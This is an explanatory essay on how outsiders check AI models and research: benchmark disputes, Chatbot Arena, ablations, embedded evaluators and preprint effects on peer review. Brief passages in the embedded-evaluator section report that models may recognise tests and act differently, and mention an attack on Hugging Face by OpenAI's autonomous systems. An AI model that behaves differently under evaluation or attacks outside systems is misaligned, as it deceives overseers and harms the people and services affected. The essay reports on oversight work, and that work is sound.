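On 15 November 2022, Meta opened a public demo of Galactica, a set of six language models designed for scientific tasks such as summarising publications and annotating proteins (Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Goujon, 2025, *Galactica's dis-assemblage*). People soon found that Galactica could write false text that looked like science. Snoswell and Burgess called such text "alarmingly plausible nonsense" (2022, *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*). The team paused the demo on 17 November (*Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days*, 2022).

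No conference could have reviewed Galactica in two days. But users can spot plausible nonsense only if they already know the subject. A student trying to learn chemistry might believe an article that a chemist would recognise as false.

People also couldn't tell how often Galactica was wrong from the examples posted online, because users share the most striking failures and not the dull correct answers. To measure an error rate, someone has to choose the questions in advance and mark every answer, as researchers do in an experiment. MIT Technology Review, in an extract quoted in Slashdot's *Meta's Latest Large Language Model Survived Only Three Days Online*, pointed out that a large body of research had already described how language models state falsehoods as facts. A reviewer who knew that research could have asked Meta for an error rate before the launch.

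Rare failures are harder to find by running the model. If a model fails once in 10,000 tries, someone who tries it 100 times has about a 1% chance of seeing the failure. A million tries by many people would produce about 100 failures, but somebody would still have to notice them and realise that they had a common cause. ColabFold, a widely used tool, had a random-seed bug until months after publication, and each prediction the bug affected looked normal.

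Snoswell and Burgess mention that Yann LeCun, by then Meta's chief AI scientist, complained about the negative response to Galactica. LeCun's plan for public review had relied on reasoned reports, but the response to Galactica was mostly posts on Twitter.

Meta could at least switch the demo off. The code remained available to everyone, according to Snoswell and Burgess, and the team still offered the models to researchers. Developers can take weights off a model hub, but they can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Relying on the public to find a model's faults is therefore riskier with weights than with a demo. If users discover something dangerous, the developers can warn people and publish a corrected version, but anyone with a copy of the old one can keep running it.

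### Do users catch false test scores?

Developers often compare language models on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks given to every model. On 5 September 2024, Matt Shumer, founder of the start-up OthersideAI, announced the open model Reflection 70B. He called it the world's top open-source model and said it beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on every benchmark tested. Davison's *IBM experts break down LLM benchmarks and best practices* recounts that outsiders ran their own tests and could not reproduce the scores, and that Shumer apologised five days after the announcement. Shumer later admitted that the model had not achieved the results originally reported, according to The Decoder's *World's best open source model falls short of promised performance* (2024).

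Public testing worked well here. It took less than a week, and the testers didn't need anybody's permission. However, they could show only that the scores were too high, not why. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company had supplied the training data, found the cause, a bug in the evaluation code, which runs the benchmarks and marks the answers. The bug had inflated the scores on some tests, including two sets of maths problems called MATH and GSM8K, according to VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report*. Chaudhary released the evaluation code and the training data as well as the weights, so other people could check this account. A reviewer who had seen only a written description of the tests would probably have missed the bug too.

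Rerunning a benchmark doesn't reveal faults in the benchmark itself or in how the developers prepared for it. For example, if developers train a model on internet text that happens to include the test questions and answers, everyone who reruns the test will get the same inflated score. To detect this, testers need either the training data or new questions that the developers have never seen.

### Can public votes show which model is best?

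Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks language models by public vote. A user types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the more helpful answer, as *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) explains. The site turns these votes into a score for each model. It is probably the closest thing to a formal system for judging models by use.

The scores work like those of chess players. On the usual scale, the chance that voters prefer model A to model B is:

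P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

Two models with equal scores each win half the time, and a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time.

This method avoids some of the problems with benchmarks. Users write their own questions, so developers can't train a model on a fixed list of answers, and hiding the names prevents voters from favouring a famous company. But developers can still tune a model to the subjects and answer styles popular on the site, which *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* lists as a risk. Voters may also prefer a confident but wrong answer, especially on a subject they don't know.

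*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena let a small group of companies test several versions of a model privately and then submit only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most during the period studied.

Reporting only the highest score among several versions of a model would inflate a company's result even if all the versions were equally good. Each score is slightly off because it depends on which users happened to vote and what they asked. If a company enters ten identical copies of a model and reports only the highest score, that score will be too high by about 1.5 times the standard deviation of this error. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the company gains about 15 points by luck.

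The company can gain more if the versions differ, because it can also pick the one that voters really do like best. In the researchers' simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. With that increase, a model that wins half its contests against a rival would appear to win nearly two thirds. The researchers also entered several versions of models on the real site and found that a company could gain an advantage even when the versions were identical or almost identical.

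Testing several versions before a release is ordinary engineering. The ranking becomes misleading when one company can do this and hide its failures while another submits a single model and must accept its score. More voters would reduce the part of the gain that is due to luck, but they couldn't correct for the selection because voters never learn how many versions the company discarded, which a reviewer could at least ask about.

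### Does a working model confirm its authors' explanation?

A model can do what its authors say, but for a different reason than the one they give. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), from the Singapore research lab Sapient, is a well-documented example. Guan Wang and colleagues posted a preprint about it on 8 June 2025, and discussions of it on X received more than 4 million views.

HRM solves puzzles from a benchmark called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, where the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. HRM scored 41%, which was striking because it had only 27 million parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), far fewer than most language models. The preprint attributed the score to HRM's brain-inspired design, in which one part of the network plans slowly while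 another works quickly on the details.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reran the model using Sapient's released code and published the results in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. The team began with 100 puzzles that are not available online, so nobody could have trained a model on them. HRM solved 32%, 9 points lower than on the public puzzles. The two sets may not be equally hard, and the team thought the drop was on the high side of normal. If HRM had merely fitted itself to the public puzzles, they would have expected a score of about 10% or less. So the model did work, and its score on the hidden puzzles was impressive for its size.

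The team then changed one part of the system at a time to see which parts mattered, a kind of experiment called an ablation.

| What ARC Prize changed | What happened on the public puzzles |
|---|---|
| Replaced HRM's design with an ordinary transformer of the same size | The score came within about 5 points of HRM's |
| Let the model revise its answer once instead of not at all | The score rose by 13 points |
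| Let it go through 8 rounds instead of 1 | The score doubled |
| Left out 560 of the 960 training puzzles | The score fell from 41% to 31% |
| Made 300 altered copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | The score stayed close to its maximum |

The brain-inspired design therefore made little difference. Even the 5-point gap may be partly because HRM does more computation than a transformer with the same number of parameters. Most of the benefit came from an "outer loop", which feeds the model's answer back into it to be improved. The preprint described this loop only briefly. The loop mattered most during training. A model trained to revise its answers scored over 15 points higher than one that wasn't, even when both answered in a single pass.

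The rerun also showed that HRM can't attempt a new puzzle until someone trains it again, because it identifies each puzzle by a code number that it has to learn in training. Its developers train it on the example pairs from the same puzzles that they later test it on. It never sees the answers to the test grids during training, and ARC Prize states that no data leaked. Someone who ran the released model on the public puzzles would see it score well and might never learn that it has to be retrained for new ones.

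Later work is consistent with the finding about HRM's design. The Tiny Recursive Model, which has about 7 million parameters and a single network instead of HRM's two parts, scored about 45% on the same benchmark. Its paper won first place in ARC Prize's paper awards. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) took up a similar question, using the released weights to investigate how much of the model's score comes from its design, from extra computation while answering, or from information specific to the puzzles.

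The HRM case combined running the model with the kind of scrutiny expected in peer review. Sapient's release of the code made the rerun possible, and ARC Prize could do things that reviewers rarely have time for. Its researchers also did what a demanding reviewer asks authors to do, and ordinary users don't: they removed the supposedly important part to see whether the score dropped. The scoring run on the hidden puzzles cost only $148.50, but the wider analysis took a skilled researcher's time, and ARC Prize chose HRM because so many people were talking about it. Most models on Hugging Face attract few downloads, and an outsider is unlikely to study them this closely.

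### What if reviewers approve a model that nobody else can run?

In May 2024, *Nature* published a paper on AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's successor to the model inside ColabFold. AlphaFold 3 can predict how proteins fit together with other molecules, including DNA and RNA. The paper had passed peer review, but *Nature* had not required the authors to publish their code.

Roland Dunbrack of Fox Chase Cancer Center, one of the AlphaFold 3 paper's reviewers, repeatedly asked for the code during the review and did not get it, according to a protest letter that Dunbrack and other researchers sent to *Nature* on 14 May. More than 1,000 scientists eventually signed the letter, which Retraction Watch covered in *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). In GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*, Stephanie Wankowicz of the University of California, San Francisco, described the emails that researchers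 exchanged within an hour of publication: "We can't test them. We can't reproduce them."

DeepMind offered a free web server instead. Biologists could usefully test AlphaFold 3 by entering a protein whose shape they had already worked out in the laboratory and checking whether the prediction matched. But they couldn't see how the program worked, change it or run it on their own computers, so they couldn't do an experiment like ARC Prize's or build another tool like ColabFold. DeepMind said that the server balanced access for researchers against its commercial interests, since its sister company Isomorphic Labs was using the model to develop drugs.

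*Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an opinion piece from the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, says that *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, appeared to give biosecurity and ethics as reasons for publishing the AlphaFold3 paper without its code. It calls the concern understandable but argues that the paper should have stayed on bioRxiv until other people could reproduce the results. On this view, a journal should publish a result only when readers can test it, because the approval of a few reviewers is not enough.

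DeepMind changed its mind within days, after more than 500 people had signed the letter, and promised to release the model for academic use within six months. It released the code on 11 November 2024. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but only academics could get the weights, as Nature's *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open* reported. They had to fill in a form and wait two or three days for approval, according to Goddard's *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* (2024).

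Other groups had been building similar models from the published description. The start-up Chai Discovery posted a preprint about its model Chai-1 in the autumn of 2024, and researchers at MIT posted one about Boltz-1 that November. The MIT team released Boltz-1's weights and training code and allowed companies to use them. For several months, outsiders could examine these models, which were described only in unreviewed preprints, more thoroughly than the model published in *Nature*.

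### What can outsiders check when a company keeps the weights?

Many companies sell access to a language model and publish a technical report about it, but don't release the weights. Outsiders can still send the model questions and mark its answers. They can write new questions to see whether a high benchmark score was partly due to memorised answers.

Testers who can use a model only through a company's service can't search its training data for old test questions, or retrain it without some part of its design, as ARC Prize did with HRM. They also can't keep a copy. If the company updates the model, a tester who gets a different score a month later may not know whether the first test was wrong or the model has changed. Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer of Hugging Face, has said that evaluators may need the weights to reproduce a test, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR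 Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Solaiman also pointed out that a product often contains more than a model. An AI agent, which carries out tasks, combines a model with other software known as a harness. With a better harness, a weaker model can outperform a stronger one. Trying two agents may therefore show someone which product to buy but not which model is better.

Some risks arise before the public can try a model. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for safety, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model is not enough, because a company may already have used it internally for a long time. The safety of that use also depends on how the company monitors the model and responds to warning signs, which outsiders can't observe. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo gives the example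 of the 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems, where it says the problem arose much earlier in development than the stage at which outsiders usually test a model.

### What can embedded evaluators publish?

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let outside researchers work inside their companies as embedded evaluators, who can see material that the companies won't publish. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that some of its information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people, so it would show evaluators the evidence and let them tell the public what they concluded.

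Anthropic started by letting six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, use internal tools much as its own risk assessors do. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require them to remove information in certain sensitive categories, and it decides what falls into those categories, as EconoTimes reported.

On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any information that wasn't already public. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. METR discloses this in the report and lists which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said the redacted details could have helped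 other AI developers move faster.

In ordinary peer review, readers can eventually read the paper the reviewers assessed and disagree with their judgment. Readers of METR's report, however, have to trust METR about most of the evidence. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have interpreted it differently.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The published terms for two of them show how much the arrangements limit what the public will learn:

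- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months and plans two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it in another way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms.
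- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to examine OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. It will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. OpenAI can also request redactions, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Both organisations can tell the public how the restrictions affected their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the agreement. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full report without redactions.

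In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce states that the access it has isn't comparable. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group called Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme, since nobody had forced OpenAI to start it, but agreed that it fell short of Altman's promise.

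The evaluators can look for problems that no customer could find by using the product, but the assessments announced so far focus on safety. They wouldn't normally cover, for instance, whether a technical report compared a model fairly with its rivals.

### Can a computer check the result instead?

Outsiders may not need special access or a reviewer's opinion to know that a mathematical proof is correct. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis that its AI had found, along with a version of the proof that a computer program called Lean had checked.

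The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which can be described as a row of switches and a list of rules. Each rule gives a position for three of the switches, and at least one of the three has to be in the position given. The task is to find a setting of the switches that satisfies every rule, or to show that none exists. Trying every setting soon becomes hopeless, because each extra switch doubles the number of possibilities. Ten switches have 1,024 settings, and a few hundred have more settings than there are atoms in the observable universe. Researchers knew some shortcuts, but the time needed still grew exponentially. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that this would be true of any method, but OpenAI's AI found one whose running time doesn't grow exponentially.

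Lean checks that each step of a proof follows from earlier steps and the basic rules of mathematics. Anyone can rerun the check and should get the same answer. Unlike a benchmark score, the result doesn't depend on the choice of test questions or on a model's training data.

People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean means what the authors say it means, as *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) pointed out. Lean would also accept a flawless proof of the wrong statement. The computer scientist Stefan Szeider checked the statement and found, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, that it expresses the intended result correctly. The Lean version proves a somewhat weaker bound on running time than the main theorem in OpenAI's paper, but this bound still grows more slowly than any exponential, which is enough to refute the hypothesis.

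Szeider also worked out that the new method is no better than trying every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 switches or rules, a number with more than 39,000 digits. The paper doesn't mention this. No computer could store such a puzzle, so the discovery changes what researchers know about the limits of computing without speeding up any real task. Checking the proof in Lean could not have revealed this limitation, because it isn't an error in the proof, but a good reviewer asks authors to explain limitations of this kind.

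The proof was also very hard to read. OpenAI asked Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, to lead the effort to understand, verify and release it, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. OpenAI neither paid them nor asked them to sign confidentiality agreements. Impagliazzo called the first version completely unreadable, so the group prepared a clearer one before publication, according to the Chinese science journalist 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*. They planned to write a proof that people can follow in full and to hold two review meetings, one online by the end of 2026 and one in person in 2027. The meetings are mainly a chance to understand why the theorem is true, since readers can already be confident that it is.

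Most results in machine learning can't be settled this way. Lean could check a theorem about how a training method behaves, but the claim that one model transcribes Welsh better than another has to be tested on recordings of people speaking. Someone has to choose those recordings, and other people can reasonably argue about whether the choice was fair.

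## Who gets the credit?

Researchers rarely earn money from a single result. Their reward is mostly recognition through citations, which employers and funders look at. Posting a paper before review might bring more citations and might sway the reviewers. Credit is harder to assign once a result becomes a model or a tool, because many of the people who make it work did not help write the paper.

### Do early preprints collect more citations?

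*Citation Count Analysis for Papers with Preprints* (Feldman, Lo and Ammar, 2018) compares papers posted on arXiv before acceptance with those posted afterwards. It covers 4,392 papers from 16 leading computer-science conferences, published between 2007 and 2016. The researchers didn't know every conference's decision date, so they counted a paper as early if it appeared on arXiv no later than 28 days after the submission deadline.

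The early papers had 65% more citations in the calendar year after the conference. Feldman and colleagues estimated this with a formula in which each characteristic of a paper multiplies its expected citations:

expected citations = exp(starting value + an amount for each characteristic)

Papers posted early had about 65% more citations (the coefficient was 0.503, and exp(0.503) is 1.65). Allowing for chance, the real difference could plausibly be from 41% to 94%. The analysis also included the conference, how long the paper had been on arXiv, and the h-index of its best-known author. (An author with an h-index of 20 has written 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.) The difference associated with an author's fame was even larger. Papers with an author whose h-index was 42 or more had nearly three times as many citations as papers whose authors all had 6 or less.

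Feldman and colleagues warned that their result doesn't show that early posting causes citations. Authors may post their strongest papers at once and hold back the doubtful ones, and the strong papers would have been cited more anyway. Extra time online is a less likely explanation, because the formula already allowed for it. To test whether early posting causes citations, a conference would have to choose at random which authors post early, and Feldman and colleagues invited organisers to try this.

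A more recent study of French publications, *An analysis of the effects of open science indicators on citations* (2025), found a smaller difference, with preprinted publications receiving 19% more citations. The two figures measure different things, though, because the French study compared publications with and without a preprint, while Feldman and colleagues looked only at papers on arXiv and at when they were posted.

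An average gain is also a poor guide to what a typical author can expect. *From Rapid Release to Reinforced Elite* (2025) reports that citations are more unequal among preprints than among journal articles, so a few papers get an even larger share of the attention. But an author no longer needs to publish in a journal to be cited in one. *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals* (2026) reports that journals increasingly cite papers that have only ever been preprints.

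### Are conferences more likely to accept papers that are already online?

ICLR is a good place to look for an answer because it also publishes its decisions on rejected papers. In *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2021) searched arXiv for papers submitted to ICLR from 2017 to 2020. The table shows ICLR's acceptance rate for each group.

| Year | Posted before the decision | Not posted, as reported | Not posted, recalculated |
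|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 59.33% | 45.88% | 46% |
| 2018 | 62.39% | 41.23% | 48% |
| 2019 | 45.36% | 26.37% | 29% |
| 2020 | 30.48% | 17.22% | 26% |

The last column is there because some of the reported figures are inconsistent. Wang and colleagues give an overall acceptance rate of 26.5% for 2020, when 416 of the 2,558 papers were on arXiv before the decision. If ICLR had accepted 30.48% of those and 17.22% of the rest, the overall rate would have been about 19%. The overall rate implies that about 26% of the papers not posted were accepted, so the gap in 2020 was probably closer to 5 percentage points than to 13. Posted papers still did better in all four years.

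*What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) matched 14,012 papers to arXiv and also found that posted papers did better. It concludes that posting increases a paper's chances, but the comparison can't establish that, because good papers may be more likely to be posted. Papers posted at or after submission had an acceptance rate about 6 points higher than papers posted earlier. Some authors may have waited for encouraging reviews before posting, in which case the good reviews led to the preprint.

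Revision is another possible explanation. In *An Open Review of OpenReview*, Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues (2020) found that papers already online for more than three months before ICLR's deadline did better than newer ones in every year from 2017 to 2020. They thought other conferences had probably rejected many of the older papers. If so, their authors already had one set of reviews to help them revise.

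Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Causal Effect of Early ArXiving on Paper Acceptance*, tried to remove such differences. They took 1,486 papers that were on arXiv before ICLR's reviewing deadline in 2018–2022 and paired each with one that wasn't. The papers in each pair were similar in 18 respects, including year, topic, length, number of authors, the authors' citations and the rank of their institutions.

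Before any correction for quality, early posting seemed to raise the chance of acceptance by roughly 10 percentage points. But the posted papers also collected about twice as many citations over three years as their partners. Elazar and colleagues took this as a sign that the posted papers were better in ways that the 18 measurements had missed. They used the difference in citations to estimate how much of the gap came from quality:

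effect of posting = difference in acceptance rate − difference in the share of highly cited papers

Suppose that ICLR accepted 40% of the posted papers and 30% of their partners, and that 28% of the posted papers and 20% of the partners became highly cited. The gap in acceptance is 10 percentage points and the gap in citation is 8, which leaves 2 points for the effect of posting.

Elazar and colleagues counted citations from the day each paper first appeared anywhere, so papers posted early had no extra time to collect them. They tried nine definitions of "highly cited". The estimated effect of posting early was below 4 points for seven of them, and for four it was too small to tell apart from zero. With the strictest definition, the top tenth of papers after three years, it was about 2 points.

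This is the best evidence that early posting has little effect on acceptance, but it depends on two assumptions. One is that early posting doesn't itself bring citations. If posting caused part of the 65% that Feldman and colleagues found, the formula subtracts too much, and the true effect on acceptance is larger. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check this assumption with their data.

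The other assumption is that quality raises acceptance and citations by similar amounts. That is doubtful, since reviewers' scores barely predicted citations among the papers NeurIPS accepted in 2014. A randomised trial would avoid both problems. Elazar and colleagues knew of no such trial and called for one, as Feldman and colleagues had five years earlier.

### How often do reviewers know whose paper they are reading?

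Double-blind conferences have some reason to hide authors' names from reviewers. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (2026) lists several studies in which reviewers who could see the names favoured famous researchers and prestigious institutions, though Elazar and colleagues mention one that found no such bias. Submitted papers omit the names, but a reviewer who searches for the title online may find a preprint that includes them.

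For *To ArXiv or not to ArXiv* (2022), Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues asked ICML 2021 reviewers in an anonymous survey whether they had deliberately searched online for any paper they were reviewing. Of the 753 who answered, 269 (36%) said yes.

In a survey of ICML reviewers, 36% of those who answered said they had searched online for a paper they were assigned to review. Only 16% of the reviewers answered, though people often quote the result as "over a third of reviewers". If none of the others had searched, the share would be 6%. Rastogi and colleagues thought it more likely that 36% was too low, because people who had tried to get around the double-blind rule might prefer not to answer. At EC, a smaller conference on economics and computation, about half of the reviewers answered, and 42% of those said they had searched.

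A search for a paper under review can succeed only if the paper is already online. In 2021, 36% of ICML submissions were on arXiv before the end of the review period. By 2023, over 50% were, and over a quarter were there before the submission deadline, according to *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025).

Reviewers seldom came across these preprints in their ordinary work. ICML required its 2021 reviewers to say whether they had seen each paper outside reviewing, and for papers with a preprint they said yes 8.4% of the time. *The Role of Author Identities in Peer Review* (2023) reports that most reviewers at ITCS 2023, a theoretical computer science conference, said they neither knew nor could guess who had written the paper.

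In *The Double Bind*, Pranav, Storks and Lauscher (2026) surveyed 75 researchers in language processing and found that 91% had at some point reviewed a paper whose authors or institution they knew. At 8% per paper, a reviewer would have about a 90% chance of this happening at least once in 28 papers, so the two surveys don't contradict each other.

### Do preprints help prestigious institutions more?

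A preprint reveals where its authors work, which might help them if they are at a famous laboratory but do nothing, or even harm them, if they are at an unknown university. Famous institutions get slightly more attention. ICML reviewers had already seen preprints from the top-ranked institutions 10.9% of the time, compared with 7.2% for the others. Rastogi and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.06 between an institution's rank and the visibility of its preprints.

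Greater visibility does not necessarily change whether a paper is accepted. Tran and colleagues compared ICLR 2020 papers with the same average reviewer score to see whether area chairs were more likely to accept those on arXiv. For papers from Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Cornell, being on arXiv helped as much as an extra 0.67 points on the average score. The effect was equivalent to 0.05 points for the rest of the top ten universities and 0.08 for universities outside the top ten, both small enough to be chance.

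The result for the three universities is less solid than it looks, because Tran and colleagues grouped them after seeing in the same data that area chairs favoured them. If someone checks ten universities and picks the three with the largest advantage, some of that advantage is probably luck, which can also affect a second test on the same papers. But the method could also miss some bias, because comparing papers with equal scores would hide any advantage reviewers had already given famous authors in those scores.

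Other studies of ICLR and ICML reach different conclusions. Without the correction for quality, Elazar and colleagues estimated that early posting helped papers from the top ten institutions by about 2 points and all other papers by about 12, the opposite of what critics of preprints fear. The estimates were so uncertain that the true effects could be the same or quite different. The study found no sign of unfairness, but it doesn't show that preprints are fair to everyone.

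Rastogi and colleagues found that ICML accepted more papers from higher-ranked institutions, but the correlation was slightly weaker among papers with a preprint (0.11) than among papers without one (0.16). If preprints were the main way prestige influenced reviewers, the correlation should have been stronger among papers with a preprint.

*Bias at the Borderline* (2026), the newest study of ICLR, supports the critics. It also compared papers with equal scores. Where a preprint made the authors identifiable, papers from less prestigious institutions had an acceptance rate 3.4 percentage points lower than papers from more prestigious ones. Without such a preprint, the difference was only 0.2 points. The study found a similar pattern between authors from rich Western countries and those from elsewhere, but not between men and women. It notes that authors choose whether to post a preprint, and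 that the area chair may never have seen it.

Both studies that found an advantage looked at papers with equal scores. Prestige is most likely to matter there, because an area chair has to choose between papers that reviewers rated equally. An advantage limited to borderline cases would barely change an average over all submissions, which may be why Elazar and colleagues didn't find one.

### Why did the ACL stop banning preprints around its deadlines?

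In 2018, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the leading conferences on language processing, began restricting preprints to try to protect double-blind review. Authors could not post or update a preprint under their own names from one month before the submission deadline until the decision. They could post one earlier if they declared it when they submitted the paper.

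A group with plenty of people and computers could avoid the ban by finishing early and posting its paper five weeks before the deadline, while a student who finished the night before had to stay silent for months. Some of the researchers Pranav and colleagues interviewed complained about this, and one said the rule had slowed down junior researchers, who need to be noticed.

ICML did not ban posting preprints in the month before its deadline. Its reviewers had seen 8.1% of the preprints posted in that month and 8.6% of those posted earlier. This suggests that the preprints ACL still allowed were about as likely to reveal their authors to reviewers as the ones it banned. The ban could therefore protect anonymity only by discouraging people from posting at all.

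On 12 January 2024, ACL dropped the ban, starting with its 15 February deadline. Submitted papers must still be anonymous, but authors can now post and discuss them elsewhere at any time. ACL asked authors not to publicise their papers too widely, because that would make it hard to find reviewers who didn't know who wrote them. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for these conferences, said it would give priority to reviews from people who don't know the authors, and that conferences would create awards for papers whose authors had not publicised them.

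Authors quickly took advantage of the change. Pranav and colleagues checked 46,923 papers from ACL's conferences and journals and found that the share with a preprint online during review rose from 20% in 2023 to 39% in 2024 and 48% in 2025. Preprints were already becoming more common, but the new rule very probably caused such a sudden jump.

Early posting increased most at the institutions that publish the most. In 2019, the 50 institutions with the most ACL papers and those ranked below 250th both posted just under 8% of their papers early. By 2025, the top 50 posted 52% early, compared with 36% for the lower-ranked group. Researchers at the most productive institutions are therefore now more likely to get any advantage that early posting brings.

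Pranav and colleagues also examined 1,923 ACL reviews from late 2023 to mid-2025, in which reviewers had stated whether they knew who wrote the paper. Reviewers who knew gave papers from the top 50 institutions an average of 3.47 out of 5, compared with 3.21 from those who didn't. Scores for papers from other institutions showed no clear difference. But for papers from the lowest-ranked group of institutions, an AI model found vague complaints in 28% of reviews by people who knew who wrote the paper, compared with 49% of reviews by those who didn't.

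The data cover only accepted papers. Pranav and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since all the papers had met the same standard and differences in scores should come from the reviewers. But accepted papers still vary in quality, and a reviewer may know who wrote a paper because it is good enough for people to be talking about it. The higher scores could therefore be partly deserved.

They conclude that the ban failed to protect the people it was meant for. They base this mostly on the survey and interviews, in which many people said that preprints made no difference to their own papers. But 76% of those surveyed agreed that preprints help authors at well-resourced institutions more. The figures on posting and scores fit that opinion and suggest that the ban did limit one advantage of large institutions, even if it did little for anyone else.

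### When does a preprint's date settle who was first?

A preprint gives its authors a public, dated record. If two groups reach the same result independently, anyone can look up who posted first. This matters most to authors whose papers get rejected. One participant interviewed by Zhou and colleagues said that without a preprint, a team with a rejected paper has no proof that it did the work.

Some researchers worry that a rival will read their preprint, copy the idea and publish it first. Zhou and colleagues looked at earlier research and reported little evidence that this happens.

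A preprint's date shows only when the authors posted it, not when they had the idea. If two similar papers appear two days apart, the group that posted first has a stronger formal claim, but both groups probably started work months before.

A preprint's date also applies to only one version. wav2vec 2.0 appeared as a preprint in June 2020, but the error rates of 4.8% and 8.2% first appeared in the October version. A group that had reported such a result in August could fairly have said it was first, even though the preprint's original date was earlier.

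Authors can claim an idea by posting an unfinished paper and filling in the evidence later, a practice known as flag-planting. ACL banned updates as well as new preprints to stop people from posting a placeholder just before the ban began. Elazar and colleagues doubted that flag-planting was common, and knew of no study that had measured it. Feldman and colleagues describe a case in which nobody cheats. Two researchers independently invent the same method. One posts it immediately and the other waits for a conference to accept it. Both papers pass review, but by the time the second appears, most people know the method from the first and cite only that.

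Conferences also have their own rules about which earlier work authors must take into account. Under ACL's policy:

- Authors have to cite all relevant papers that have passed peer review, but ACL may excuse them for missing a preprint, especially a recent or little-cited one.
- If a preprint has since passed review, authors should cite the reviewed version, either alone or together with the preprint.
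- A paper that appeared less than three months before the deadline counts as simultaneous work. Authors should still discuss it if they can, but they don't have to run experiments to compare their method with it.
- Authors must credit any work that influenced them, however it was published.

Someone who posts a method in December can't expect ACL to count that work against a similar paper submitted in mid-February. The earlier date still helps with readers, who don't follow ACL's rules when deciding whom to cite. NeurIPS had a stricter rule in 2025 and treated arXiv papers like published ones.

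Some useful ideas are announced outside a paper. When Yoshitaka Moriwaki and Minkyung Baek worked out how to make AlphaFold2 predict protein complexes, they announced it in publicly dated posts on Twitter. Moriwaki later became an author of the ColabFold paper. Baek did not, although ColabFold used Baek's simpler method. The order of the posts didn't decide who became an author, but this doesn't mean that anyone was treated unfairly, because Moriwaki may well have done other work for the project.

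### Who gets the credit for a tool that many people built?

ColabFold's developers ask users to cite AlphaFold as well as ColabFold, which is fair because ColabFold runs DeepMind's model. But the request works only if users see it. A biologist who uses the ColabFold server through another program, such as ChimeraX or Phenix, may never open a ColabFold page and may cite only that program.

A citation also credits only the people listed as authors on the cited version. A researcher who cites the first ColabFold preprint leaves out the three authors who joined the team later.

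Patrick von Platen had no part in the original wav2vec 2.0 paper but later added the model to Hugging Face's Transformers library. Von Platen then co-authored the paper on XLS-R, the larger multilingual model that followed in 2021. Moving a model to another library can therefore lead to authorship of a paper, the usual form of recognition, though this may be uncommon. The volunteers who fine-tuned the earlier multilingual model for their own languages in March 2021 did similar practical work, and most of them got only a model page with their account name on it.

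The table shows where a reader could find the names of people who did different kinds of work on the two projects.

| Work | Example | Where the credit appears |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing the method | The authors of wav2vec 2.0 and AlphaFold2 | Citations of their papers |
| Moving it to another library | Patrick von Platen | The file history on Hugging Face, and later the author list of XLS-R |
| Fine-tuning it for a language | Volunteers on Hugging Face | Their own model pages |
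| Repairing a fault | Kevin Pan, for ColabFold | The project's log |
| Running a free server | The ColabFold team | Citations of the ColabFold paper, if users know that they used the server |

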